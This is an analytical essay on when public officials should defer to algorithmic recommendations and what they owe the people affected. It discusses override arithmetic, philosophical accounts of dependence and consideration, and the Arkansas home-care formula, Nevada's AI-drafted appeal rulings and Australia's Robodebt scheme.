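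The information must also be where the official will look. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after wrongly identifying it as a military aircraft. The ship had a list of civilian flights, and its instruments showed that the plane was climbing, which an attacking plane would not have done. But the crew missed the flight on the list, partly because they were confused about time zones, and the altitude reading was on a screen far from the one that tracked the plane's path. A benefits office has more time, but it can make the same mistake if it files hospital letters in a folder that the official opens only after the decision.

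### When an override helps

Suppose that over a year the program gets 900 of 1,000 files right, and Anna overrides it in 130. She corrects 40 of its errors but changes 90 of its right answers to wrong ones, so the office makes 900 + 40 − 90 = 850 right decisions, 50 fewer than the program alone would have made.

Anna is doing much better than chance. She changes 40 per cent of the wrong recommendations and only 10 per cent of the right ones. But there are nine times as many right ones, so her occasional mistakes with them outnumber her successes. With *e*, *h* and *f* standing, as they did for the Polish clerks, for the share of outputs that are wrong, the share of wrong outputs changed and the share of right outputs changed, overrides raise accuracy only if

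*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

For yes-or-no decisions, this means that more than half of overrides must be correct. Only 31 per cent of Anna's are correct. To pass that threshold with this program, she would have to be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the program were right 95 per cent of the time, she would have to be more than 19 times as likely. As a program becomes more accurate, its reviewer must get better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, but she has fewer errors to learn from.

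Accuracy counts all errors equally, but few people would consider them equally bad. If the office wrongly pays Mr Costa, the city loses some money and may recover it. If it wrongly refuses him, he may lose his flat. Suppose that a wrong refusal is five times as harmful as a wrong payment, and let *p* be the chance that a particular refusal is wrong. Following the recommendation to refuse has an expected harm of 5*p*, while paying has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Paying is therefore better when 5*p* > 1 − *p*, which means when *p* exceeds one in six. Refusing someone whom the program recommends paying would be better only if the chance that the recommendation is wrong exceeded five in six.

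With these costs, Anna's 850 right decisions can be much better or much worse than the program's 900, depending on which recommendations she overrides.

| | Right decisions | Wrong refusals | Wrong payments | Total cost* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 900 | 45 | 55 | 280 |
| Anna overrides 130 refusals, 40 of them rightly | 850 | 5 | 145 | 170 |
| Anna overrides 130 payments, 40 of them rightly | 850 | 135 | 15 | 690 |

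*A wrong payment costs 1 and a wrong refusal costs 5.

An agency that judged its officials by accuracy alone would criticise the first Anna and the second equally.

Before she found the letter, the decision to refuse Mr Costa had a 15 per cent chance of being wrong, just under one in six. The chance is now 41 per cent. She should still refuse him if she wants to make as many correct decisions as possible, but she should pay him if she wants to limit the harm from errors.

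Neither calculation settles what she may lawfully do. If the law reserves the allowance for people who will earn less than the limit, she may have no power to pay someone who will probably exceed it. The figure of five may not be hers to choose either. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024) distinguishes the person who introduces a system to serve an organisation's goals from the person who oversees its recommendations. If Anna thinks eviction is twenty times as bad as a wrong payment and her managers think it is twice as bad, her overrides will work against their policy, possibly without either side noticing. The managers should state the ratio, so that officials can apply it and the public can object to it.

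Anna can use the ratio more safely to decide which files deserve a closer look. Say a wrong payment costs €1,000, so a wrong refusal counts as €5,000. Even before she found the letter, following the recommendation had an expected cost of 15 per cent of €5,000, or €750. A phone call certain to settle the matter would have been worth up to €750. A call with a one-in-ten chance of settling it would still have been worth €75, more than ten minutes of her time costs.

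### Following guidance that nobody can reconstruct

Most files contain no letter, and a call can't settle what someone will earn. If Anna then follows the program, she won't understand why it is right. The Dublin philosopher Ferreira argues in *Inscrutable processes* that this lack of understanding alone does not make it wrong to follow the program.

He is concerned with programs whose workings are too complex for anyone to trace. He does not defend secrecy that is a political choice, such as the Polish ministry's decision to withhold its formula. His argument starts from the difference between knowing what an instruction requires and knowing why it is a good instruction. Someone who knows both conforms knowingly, while someone who knows only what it requires merely conforms. A small child who keeps away from a hot stove because her parents told her to merely conforms, but she avoids the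 burn just as well as a child who understands heat.

Ferreira's main example is a bank manager who must decide on loans to small firms with too little financial history for an ordinary credit score. The manager could try to work out each firm's prospects, which would explain why lending to it made sense. Or he could rely on a program that assigns the firm a risk category by comparing it with past borrowers on many weak signals, such as customer reviews. If the program puts firms in the right category often enough, lending can continue to benefit both the bank and the borrowers, even though nobody can explain a particular result. Ferreira calls this a division of deliberative labour and thinks society is full of such arrangements. Patients take medical advice that they could assess only after years of training. One court may accept another's conclusion without examining its reasoning, because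 its judges do not feel competent to decide the matter themselves.

He concludes that a general demand for understanding would be harmful. People could pursue only the ends they could reason their way to alone, and would gain nothing in return. Newcomers would also be unable to join a practice, since they would have to understand it fully before taking part.

Ferreira admits that mere conformity is second-best. A manager who sees that reviews matter, but not how much, cannot apply the insight to a new case, and one who wrongly believes that reviews decide everything will apply it badly. The programs can also pick up misleading patterns in their data. Some programs that diagnose skin cancer treated a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer, because doctors more often place a ruler beside lesions that turn out to be cancerous. Anna would find it very hard to detect such a mistake if all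 she saw was "pay" or "refuse".

Ferreira is least convincing on processes that fail. He argues that people who merely conform to a bad process are not equipped to do better without it, and that we can't say in general whether a bad process is worse than none. That may be true of someone who would otherwise be lost, but Anna is right 75 per cent of the time by herself, so a program that was right in 60 per cent of cases would do real damage if she followed it. It would also repeat its errors in every office that used it, whereas officials deciding for themselves would at least make different mistakes.

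For the rest of his argument, Ferreira explicitly assumes that the process works. He also makes an exception for practices whose purpose includes understanding, such as education, and notes that some people say the same of legal judgements. A refusal of benefit is an official decision about what the law gives someone, so it may well fall under the exception. If it does, the program's accuracy could justify Anna in believing that Mr Costa will earn too much without entitling her to refuse him on that basis alone.

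The comparison with doctors and other experts is common. Ross's *AI and the Expert* also takes a layperson's reliance on experts as a model for using opaque systems ethically. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, objects to the related claim that human decisions are just as opaque as a machine's. When people give a reason for a decision, they often try to live up to it afterwards. If a senior colleague told Anna that he had refused Mr Costa because tilers are always busy in spring, she could expect him to treat the next tiler the same way, and could challenge him if he did not. An explanation attached to a program's output does not constrain the next output in this way, so Anna has to rely more heavily on the record than she would with a colleague.

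### Epistemic enslavement

If the refusal turns out to be wrong, Anna may say that she had no way of knowing. The philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven discussed this defence in 1998. He held that a user depends epistemically on a system if she can explain what she did, and why, only by referring to it. He argued that people who work with expert systems can fall into what he called epistemic enslavement, and that they are then not morally responsible for the harm they cause by acting on mistaken information.

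Emma Rooksby disputed this argument in 2009. She compares the user to someone who relies on an expert and has good reason to believe the expert's claims but cannot assess them. A patient has good reason to follow a surgeon's advice but not the advice of a stranger in a white coat, although he may be equally unable to judge either.

The same distinction applies to Anna. She may be unable to tell whether Mr Costa will earn more than €24,000 but able to find out whether anyone has tested the program, or to notice a letter it did not use. She could then be to blame for relying on the program, even if she is not to blame for a false belief about his income. Van den Hoven's account allows for this, because he also held that people responsible for a task have a further duty to make sure they can carry it out responsibly. His argument is most persuasive when someone has prevented the official from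 making such checks. If Anna had only three minutes per file, could not see what information the program used and was reprimanded for every override, it would be unfair to hold her responsible for the refusal, but her managers would have created those conditions.

A fuller explanation of the program would not necessarily make Anna less dependent on it. She could fully understand a program that refused every third applicant and still be unable to tell which refusals were wrong. She needs another way to learn the facts, such as the hospital letter or a conversation with Mr Costa.

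Under a stricter standard, which the philosophers John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley proposed in 2008, people should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if they know it to be true. Nobody can know something false, so Anna breaks this rule every time she acts on a mistaken output, even when no one could reasonably blame her. She can also break it by acting on a correct output, because a recommendation with an 85 per cent chance of being right does not give her knowledge that Mr Costa will earn too much. At best she knows that he probably will, and only if someone has established the 85 per cent figure.

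### What the track record has to show

People defer readily without any such evidence. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes deference on difficult problems as relying on something we perceive as more capable than ourselves. It contrasts a washing machine that consistently underestimates how long a cycle will take with a chatbot whose reliability varies. Anyone who has used the washing machine a few times can allow for the error, but the chatbot's answers yesterday are a poor guide to its answers today. An official is justified in deferring only if the program really is better than she is, and a confident or fluent output cannot show that.

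Anna may need the program's record on cases like Mr Costa's rather than an average, even a well-measured one. The program is right in 90 per cent of all files and 85 per cent of refusals. Suppose that 40 of the 300 refusals concerned self-employed people in the building trades, whose income varies from year to year, and that only 24 of those were right. Then Mr Costa's refusal had a 40 per cent chance of being wrong before anyone mentioned his wrist. Forty files are a small sample, but even allowing for chance, the true share of wrong refusals in this group would plausibly be at least a quarter, well above one in six.

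The record must also show whether the recommendations were correct. An office that scored its program by how often officials agreed with it would count a success every time Anna deferred, even when the program was wrong. Anna's office instead compares the recommendations with later tax returns, which exist both for the people it paid and for those it refused. Few agencies have such good evidence. Toeslagen trained its model on officials' corrections, some of which were wrong, and hotline staff never find out what happened in the homes that nobody visited.

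Lange expects few current systems to qualify as authorities. He thinks a system must, at a minimum, stay accurate in its domain, undergo continuing reliability checks, and give users a way to detect reasons not to defer to it. He thinks narrow programs for reading medical images come close when they have gone through rigorous clinical trials and let doctors question odd results. The Loomis sentencing case bears on how an agency should test a program before using it.

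The reviewer also needs a track record. EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, warns that agencies and citizens may wrongly assume both that a system will always perform reliably and that its operators will catch any anomaly. These assumptions can reinforce each other. Managers may test the program less because Anna reviews it, and Anna may check less because she believes they have tested it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* similarly objects that governments require human oversight without evidence that people can provide it. Anna's office knows that she is right 75 per cent of the time alone and that 31 per cent of her overrides are correct, but only because somebody gave her old files to decide and later compared her overrides with the tax returns. She could not have worked out either figure herself, or the one for the building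 trades, because she may see three tilers a year and their tax returns go to another department.

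## Home-care hours in Arkansas: what an official owes the person affected

Anna Berg may be right to accept her program's result about Mr Costa's income and still owe him something, such as a chance to reply or a reason he can dispute, before she refuses him. In Arkansas, thousands of people lost hours of home care without getting such a reason. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services stopped letting its nurses decide how much care a disabled or elderly person needed, and used a formula instead. By May it had cut the hours of about 4,000 people, and neither the nurses nor their managers could explain how the formula worked.

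### From a nurse's judgement to a formula

ARChoices is a programme within Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. It pays aides to wash, dress and feed people at home who would otherwise qualify for a nursing home. Until 2013 a nurse visited each applicant, asked about 30 questions and decided how many hours of care to grant. From 2013 the nurse used a standard assessment of more than 280 questions but still decided the hours. From 2016 she still asked the questions but no longer decided the hours, according to *ARChoices*, a factsheet by Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented many of the people affected. A set of rules called Resource Utilization Groups instead used her answers to sort each person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

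The nurse still visited after the software was introduced, although *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021), the fullest account of the case, describes the software as replacing her visit. People therefore asked her about the cuts, but she had less power than a clerk in a Polish job centre, who could at least choose another profile.

Three organisations had a part in the result. InterRAI, a non-profit coalition, licensed the sorting rules to the state. A software company turned the rules into a program. The department decided how many hours each group would get, and Legal Aid reports that the department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind those numbers. Officials told the public that computers would be cheaper than nurses and would not favour anyone. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court ordered information* adds that the federal Medicaid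 agency had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an "objective tool".

Ethel Jacobs was 90 and bedridden, with advanced dementia and a feeding tube. Her care fell from 46 to 35 hours a week, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas's *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016). The program recorded an amputee as having no foot problems and reduced his care. It gave someone with quadriplegia, dementia and schizophrenia the same hours as someone with quadriplegia alone. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help getting into her wheelchair, asked the official who had filled in her questionnaire why her hours had been cut. The official could only reply, "that's what the computer is showing me" (Silk, *The Algorithm Made Me Do It*, 2024). Silk also writes that the algorithm did not consider cerebral palsy, but Legal Aid's factsheet lists it among the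 diagnoses that count, so the fault may have been in the state's software rather than the rules.

The department found in May 2016 that it had cut the hours of 47 per cent of recipients. We can't tell from that figure how many cuts were mistaken, because some nurses may have been too generous before. The seven people who later sued in a state court put their average cut at 43 per cent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), but people with large cuts are the most likely to sue. The department released no figures on the size of the cuts or on who had gained hours.

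### What the courts decided

In July 2016 a federal judge ordered the department not to reduce Jacobs's hours before the trial, but he declined to stop it using the assessment tool, according to the docket in Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016). That ruling was narrower than the one Calo and Citron describe, in which the judge barred the department from automating home-care decisions until it could explain them. At the trial in October, Jacobs's lawyer, Kevin De Liban, asked Brant Fries, who had designed the sorting rules, to work through her case by hand. Fries found that the software had put her in too mild a category.

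In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas agreed with Jacobs that the department had not given her adequate notice. It rejected her claim that the programme lacked ascertainable standards, meaning standards people can find out. The court ordered the department to restore her hours until it gave her specific written reasons for a cut. The order covered only Jacobs, though the department promised to correct its notices for everyone.

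On 14 May 2018 a state judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the department from using the formula for anybody until the department had adopted the rule properly. He found that the public notice of the rule had not described the nature and significance of the change. The department responded with an emergency rule. Griffen suspended that rule and held the department in contempt, though the state's supreme court later overturned the contempt order, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Neither Griffen nor the federal judge ruled on whether the formula generally gave people the right number of hours.

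Other American courts have also treated an inaccurate decision and an unexplained one as separate wrongs. In Idaho, a federal court found in 2016 that a tool for setting disabled people's care budgets was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived them of benefits. More than 18 per cent of the records behind the tool contained incomplete or unbelievable information. The court also found the agency's letters unlawful because they did not explain the cuts. In Houston, a school district dismissed teachers partly because of a secret formula, and the court objected that teachers could not reproduce or challenge their scores. But it dismissed the claim that the formula was too crude, because the constitution lets a government use crude tools.

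### A correct cut that nobody can explain

Suppose Fries had found no mistake, and 35 hours were enough for Jacobs. Her son would still have had a letter that did not explain why she was losing 11 hours of help a week. Would the department have wronged her?

Someone who thinks only accuracy matters will say that people need reasons only so that they can find errors. People in Arkansas received few reasons. De Liban found out what was wrong with the formula by comparing its code and the assessment handbook with the cases of more than 150 people who had come to him for help. In a case about one woman, the federal court approved fees for 378.9 hours of legal work, half of what Legal Aid had asked for. If the formula had made no mistakes, all that work would have been wasted.

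But an explanation would also have told Jacobs's son what kind of decision the state had made. Jacobs's hours could have fallen because the nurse judged her less dependent than before, because the software had a fault, or because the department had assigned too few hours to her group. He could have challenged the nurse's judgement with a doctor's letter, or appealed if the software was at fault. If the department had simply decided to spend less on people like his mother, there would have been no error to find, and his complaint would have been with the officials and politicians who made that choice. Calo and Citron particularly object to agencies burying such choices in an automated system. They argue that an agency that wants to cut care for certain people should say so openly.

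This is a good reason to think that the wrong went beyond the errors, but it supports only a duty to explain. A department could meet that duty with a well-written, automatically printed letter that no official had read. Philosophers who think an official owes more than an explanation have offered three different accounts of what else the official owes.

### A duty to consider the case

David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue that a decision-maker owes duties of consideration to the person she decides about, and that using an opaque program sometimes violates them. The duties concern both how she forms her view of the case and how she acts on it. She can neglect such a duty and still reach the right result, like a teacher who gives an essay the mark it deserves without reading it.

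Australian law contains a similar duty. Frank Pasquale's post on AUSPUBLAW traces it to *Tickner v Chapman*, a case about a development on land that a group of First Nations women considered sacred. The minister had to consider people's representations about the site, but he relied on a summary. The judges held that he could have help understanding the material, but had to know what it contained and judge its worth for himself. A later case involved more than 700 pages of submissions. Pasquale thinks a minister with such a file must deal with the arguments that could decide the case, but need not read every page.

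By this standard, the trouble in Arkansas was that nobody both knew the facts and could act on them. The nurse could see that a man had lost a foot, but she could not add an hour to his care. The formula determined his hours from a list of answers in which the missing foot did not count as a problem. Michigan went further and removed the official altogether. From 2013 its unemployment agency used a program that compared people's claims with other records and treated discrepancies as fraud. People who sued the agency alleged that it never asked whether a false statement was deliberate, which is what separates fraud from a mistake. The agency later reviewed its fraud findings and reversed 64 per cent of them.

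The usual reply is that human officials reason opaquely too. A nurse who had used 280 answers to set 40 hours of care a week could hardly have explained why she had not chosen 38, and a tidy kitchen or a rude relative may have influenced her without her noticing. *The Automated State* (Engstrom 2024) lists the opacity of programs and their inability to give reasons among the critics' main worries. A defender of the Arkansas formula could say that it was less opaque than the nurse's reasoning. Its code ran to about 16 pages in a language that any programmer could read, and Fries could work through it by hand. If the department did not understand Jacobs's group, that was because it had not made sure that anyone on its staff could work through the code.

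This reply works against a demand to know everything that influenced a decision, because no official could meet that demand. It is much weaker against a duty of consideration, which requires the official to respond to what the person tells her. People can do that without understanding their own minds. Before 2016, a man could tell the nurse that her form had missed the point about his foot, and she could change his hours on the spot. If she refused, she would have had to give him some answer, and he could have held her to it.

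### The same disposition in every case

In *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, Vredenburgh argues that software often acts as an indifferent bureaucrat. She writes that people who discuss the ethics of government software tend to regard it as a neutral source of information or as something like a policymaker. She thinks it often resembles a street-level bureaucrat, so it makes sense to ask what moral dispositions it has. When one program handles every case, its indifference becomes part of the whole agency's character.

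Three nurses might visit the same woman and treat her differently. One is warm and tends to give people the benefit of the doubt, another is strict because she worries about the budget, and the third enters the answers and leaves. An agency staffed entirely by nurses like the first might run out of money before the end of the year. But when all three work together, each makes up for some of the others' faults, and they can argue about hard cases over lunch. If every nurse were like the third, the agency would lose those arguments along with the favouritism.

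Schmitz and Bryson describe a related trade-off, in which software can strengthen a bureaucracy's legitimacy while weakening its stewardship, or the reverse. Officials who all respond the same way are easier to control but less likely to resist an extreme policy.

The Arkansas department would have answered that a disabled woman's care should not depend on which nurse she gets. The federal Medicaid agency agreed, and in June 2018 one of its officials told Arkansas that it could not go back to letting nurses decide, because professional discretion was "subjective" (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*, 2018). De Liban replied that federal rules did not require an algorithm, and that the official had been answering a slanted letter from the state.

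A nurse who sets hours herself can give an applicant fewer because she dislikes the applicant's accent, without writing anything suspicious. A program that gives equal hours for equal answers prevents this, but only at the last step, when answers are converted into hours. Nurses in Arkansas still had to score each person's abilities, often on a scale from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent), and Legal Aid warned its clients that nurses sometimes rushed or rated people as more capable than they were. Two nurses could therefore put the same woman in different groups. A program also protects people only if it distinguishes those whose needs differ. It can be consistent and still fail to treat a man with quadriplegia and dementia equally, in any sense that matters to him, if it gives him the same hours as a man with quadriplegia alone.

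Errors also spread differently when a formula replaces nurses' judgment. Suppose ten nurses assess 100 amputees between them, and one nurse fails to see why a missing foot matters. About ten amputees get too little care, and each may do better with a different nurse next year. If a formula contains the same mistake, all 100 get too little, and a second assessment gives the same result. But the agency can correct the formula for all 100 at once, whereas it may never find out about the nurse's mistake. Uniformity therefore benefits applicants if the agency looks for faults and fixes them. The Arkansas department learned about Jacobs's misclassification only when it was in court.

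This does not fully answer Vredenburgh, who objects to indifference as well as uniformity. But it suggests a compromise in which the formula sets a minimum number of hours and a nurse can add more if she records her reason. That would protect applicants from hostile nurses while still letting sympathetic ones help. It would cost more, and applicants with sympathetic nurses would still get more hours than others.

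### Someone to bear the weight

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka argues that handing high-stakes decisions to AI can degrade people even if the AI always reaches the conclusion a human expert would have. She relies on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which people are entitled to simply because they are human moral agents. A judge owes this respect to a defendant, and a doctor to a patient, because of the relationship between them. To show this respect, somebody has to "bear the moral weight" of the decision, which means endorsing it for this particular person, aware of what it will do to that person's life, and not just reporting a result.

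Susienka also thinks the practice harms the people who hand over their decisions. A judge who must impose a sentence herself has to keep asking whether the law is good. If she only relays sentences, she may stop asking, and lose the habit of taking responsibility for the society she lives in. The Arkansas nurses fit this part of the argument well, because they still saw the patients but no longer had to defend the hours to themselves or anyone else.

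One of her supporting arguments goes too far. She says that probability tells us nothing about an individual case, and that a person deserves a judgement about herself instead of a report about people like her. But the hospital letter about Mr Costa's wrist mattered because injured tilers tend to earn less. A nurse also relies on what she has seen in other patients when she decides how long it takes to wash someone who cannot stand. It is reasonable for people to complain if an official ignores facts that set them apart from the general pattern, but not to expect her to judge them without any generalisations.

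The most serious objection is that human decisions may be worse, and so may fail applicants more than a program's would. Suppose a program leaves 50 people in every 1,000 with too little care, while nurses deciding for themselves leave 150. Requiring nurses to decide would then leave another 100 people with too little care, perhaps with nobody to help them reach the toilet, and it would be odd to tell them that the state had shown them greater respect. Susienka concedes that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, for example where human decisions would come too late, and that people who have suffered from biased officials may prefer it. She still concludes that there should be a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should debate which ones. She does not say how much accuracy would be worth giving up for that right.

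In Arkansas nobody had measured whether the nurses or the formula came closer to what people needed, so the department could not use this objection to defend itself. But removing the formula also had serious consequences, as people who needed help at home were left waiting for it. By June 2018 the department had 870 unprocessed applications and 1,360 people waiting for their annual assessment. It blamed Griffen's rulings and the federal agency's refusal to accept nurses' discretion. De Liban thought nurses could have done the work.

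Much of the conflict disappears if an official can take responsibility for a decision without having to work out the answer alone. A nurse could compare a reliable program's estimate with what she had seen, then tell Jacobs's son in person that she was setting the hours at 35 and why. Susienka doubts that such arrangements work, because she expects reviewers to feel pressure to conform and thinks their distance from the decision weakens their sense of responsibility. The Polish clerks' behavior supports her view, but that of the Allegheny screeners, who had information of their own and used it, does not. The Arkansas nurse also had her own information but was not free to act on it.

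### Signing a reason that a program wrote

When a language model writes the reasons for a decision, it can be hard to see that the official has none of her own. In Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals, as Pasquale describes it, a Google service would use the hearing transcript and the documents to recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. A referee would sign the draft if she agreed and revise it if she didn't, in which case the department would investigate the discrepancy. The plan was meant to cut the ruling process from three hours to five minutes.

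Suppose Ms Reyes left a warehouse job because of the heat. According to the draft ruling, she had no good cause to leave because she never complained to her employer. The draft omits her statement at the hearing that she had told her supervisor twice. The referee finds the draft convincing and signs it. Ms Reyes now has a ruling that includes a reason, but it isn't clear that the referee has given her one.

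A reason can be the referee's own even if somebody else drafted it, just as judges' opinions are still theirs when their clerks draft them. It becomes her own when she knows the evidence for it, thinks the reason is enough to justify the result, and would decide differently if it turned out to be false. This referee does not meet the first condition, because she does not know what Ms Reyes said about her supervisor. If Ms Reyes rang to object, the referee could only read the draft to her again, which would be little different from telling Tammy Dobbs what the computer was showing.

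Pasquale rejects the comparison with clerks. He argues that a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world she has some experience of, while a language model predicts the next piece of text and has no sense of what losing a benefit is like. He also thinks the comparison is irrelevant, because the decision-maker has to consider the case herself, whoever prepared the papers. The second argument is better, because the referee would owe Ms Reyes the same duty even if the model reasoned as well as any lawyer. Similarly, the minister in *Tickner* could not have excused himself by pointing to the skill of the summary's author.

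Whether five minutes is enough depends on what the referee already knows. A 40-minute hearing produces a transcript of about 6,000 words, which takes roughly 24 minutes to read. A referee who has never met Ms Reyes can't read that in five minutes, but one who conducted the hearing may remember the supervisor and notice the omission at once. She would be safer still if she wrote down her decision and the main ground for it before opening the draft, because the model would then be putting her reasons into words.

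American law gives referees little incentive to take this trouble. Australian courts ask whether a decision-maker considered the case, but Pasquale explains that American courts concentrate on whether the agency has explained its decision, with a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". A fluent draft can supply that connection even if nobody has thought about it. Pasquale argues that the courts' demand that an agency "articulate" its explanation suggests thought as well as words, but one verb is weak support for that reading. The Nevada scheme also encourages agreement, because only a referee who disagrees has to rewrite the ruling and trigger an investigation.

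Some rubber-stamping may be defensible. The law professor Adam Samaha, whose work Pasquale discusses, argues that it can be a sensible way for overworked officials to reach decent decisions with tolerable effort. He also doubts that anybody could audit officials for thoughtfulness, because thoughtfulness is hard to define and verify. A department could more easily test whether the referee notices a false fact inserted into a few drafts. A colleague could then correct the ruling before it goes out, even if that delays it by a day.

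### Which decisions need more than a good output

Pasquale would accept automation where the stakes are low and the rule is simple. If a video shows a driver passing a red light, a short description is explanation enough. Someone applying online for a fishing licence does not need a conversation either, if he can appeal to a person reasonably soon. Pasquale thinks such cases are relatively rare in administration. Susienka would probably reserve decisions about liberty, health and relationships for people. Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, proposes that humans keep control of decisions that involve fairness, equity or rights. This test is too broad to be much help, because almost every benefit is a right, and an agency that pays a million people the correct amount each month does not wrong them by automating the payments.

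It is more useful to ask what could go wrong for the person if nobody considered her case. The danger is greatest when the decision goes against her, when facts missing from the data could change it, and when a later correction can't make up for the harm. Home care meets all three conditions. In *Elder v. Putnam* (2021), a later case before the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, the plaintiffs said the department had ended one woman's ARChoices benefits in 2019 and restored them in 2020. They argued that restoring the benefits did not compensate her for the care and medical treatment she had gone without.

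| Decision | What the official may leave to a reliable program | What she or her agency still owes the person |
|---|---|---|
| Fining a driver filmed at a red light | The whole decision | A prompt appeal to someone who can cancel the fine |
| Paying a benefit in full | The whole decision | A letter that says how the program worked out the amount |
| Refusing Mr Costa's rent allowance | The estimate of his income | A chance to add facts before the refusal, and a reason he can dispute |
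| Rejecting an unemployment appeal | The wording of the ruling | The referee's own view of the disputed facts |
| Cutting home-care hours | A starting figure | A decision by someone who knows the person's condition and can change the hours |

An official can therefore defer to a program and still show consideration for the person affected. Anna need not estimate what tilers earn, because her program is better at that. But before she refuses Mr Costa, she should tell him which records the program used and ask whether anything has changed, so that he can mention his wrist. She should also be able to explain afterwards why his answer did or did not affect the decision. This takes a letter and a few minutes, and she needs to do it only for applications she is about to refuse.

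The Arkansas nurse could not have done as much, because the department had taken away her power to change the hours. When she told people what the computer was showing her, she was not using it to avoid responsibility, since she described her position truthfully. The department, not the nurse, failed to consider their cases. She could still score their abilities carefully, admit that she did not understand the result, and tell them about the appeal. People who appealed within ten days kept their old hours until the hearing, but might have to repay the cost of the care if they lost.

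## Australia's Robodebt scheme: who should have questioned the system

Unlike the Arkansas nurses, who could not follow the formula that cut people's care, the Australian staff who recovered overpaid benefits could do their program's arithmetic on paper, and some of them told their managers it was wrong. The Department of Human Services still used the program from 2015 to 2019 to claim debts from hundreds of thousands of people, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. In its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found it neither fair nor legal.

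### A debt made from an average

Australian law bases income support on what a person earns in each fortnight. Employers report earnings to the tax office for a longer period, often the whole financial year. Robodebt divided the reported sum evenly among the fortnights in that period and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

Suppose Leah has no work from July to December and receives unemployment benefit. In January she starts a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops receiving the benefit. By the end of June she has earned A$26,000. For simplicity, assume the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 in that fortnight.

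| July to December, 13 fortnights | What happened | What the program assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Leah's income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Total overpayment | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The department could also add a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring Leah's debt to A$6,435.

Suppose her neighbour earned his A$26,000 between July and December, hid it while he claimed the benefit, and did no work after Christmas. He owes A$6,500, but if his employer also reported one sum for the year, the program would claim A$5,850 from him too, before any penalty. Averaged income therefore cannot show whether someone cheated or reported everything correctly.

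Averaging gives the right answer for a person who earned the same amount every fortnight of the period. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), officers seldom used it before Robodebt, and usually did so with the person's agreement and other evidence of a regular income. Officials who later defended the scheme could therefore say, truthfully but misleadingly, that the department had always averaged.

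### From 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week

Human Services had compared its records with tax data for years. It used to select the roughly 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the person. If that did not explain the discrepancy, the officer asked the employer for exact payment details before deciding whether there was a debt.

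Robodebt covered 866,857 possible overpayments from its first three financial years alone. The department now sent people a letter telling them to go online and explain the difference. If they did not reply, or could not disprove the tax figure, the program averaged it and raised a debt. The overview in Tasmanian Times recounts that the planners deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters and told officers to direct people to the website. People had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had advised them to keep payslips for six months.

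In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so managers had good reason to expect that averaging would be the normal outcome. Someone who fails to answer a letter sent to an old address has given no information about when she earned her money, so her silence cannot make the average more accurate. By 27 January 2017, 76 per cent of the people who had gone through the online process, 99,404 in all, had debts based on averaging.

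Keeping an officer in the process would not have been enough to prevent this. In 2015 the department ran a manual version in which officers handled the cases but still relied on the tax figure if nobody replied. An officer following that process would have issued Leah the same false debt. The old procedure protected people because officers had a duty to look for evidence and the power to get it from employers.

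### The advice that officials already had

Human Services paid the benefits, while a separate Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the legislation. In late 2014 lawyers at Social Services warned that a debt calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law. Human Services had also tested the method that year, and the Attorney-General's Department reports that just over 95 per cent of the averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand. Some of the differences may have been small, but that result should have stopped the project until someone had measured them.

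In January 2015, Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, removed "averaging", "smoothing" and the need for new legislation from a draft brief to the minister, Scott Morrison. Morrison signed a later version in February, which said that the law would have to change but did not make clear that averaging was the reason. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March denied that the department would assess income any differently. Officials also toned down warnings as they passed them on. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes a draft email which objected that the proposal "fundamentally changes the assessment of income", wording that officials later softened.

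More advice arrived after the launch.

| When | What officials learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | A Social Services lawyer accepted averaging "as a last resort", citing no statute or case | Social Services used the advice to reassure the Ombudsman |
| During the scheme | Members of the appeals tribunal ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt | Human Services corrected those cases and went on averaging |
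| August 2018 | A law firm, Clayton Utz, concluded in a draft that averaging was not permissible | Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers found no legal basis for averaging in the case of a woman named Masterton, who had gone to court | Human Services chose to recalculate her debt as nil, hoping to end the case |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that an average could not prove a debt without further evidence of regular income | The government stopped relying on averages alone in November |

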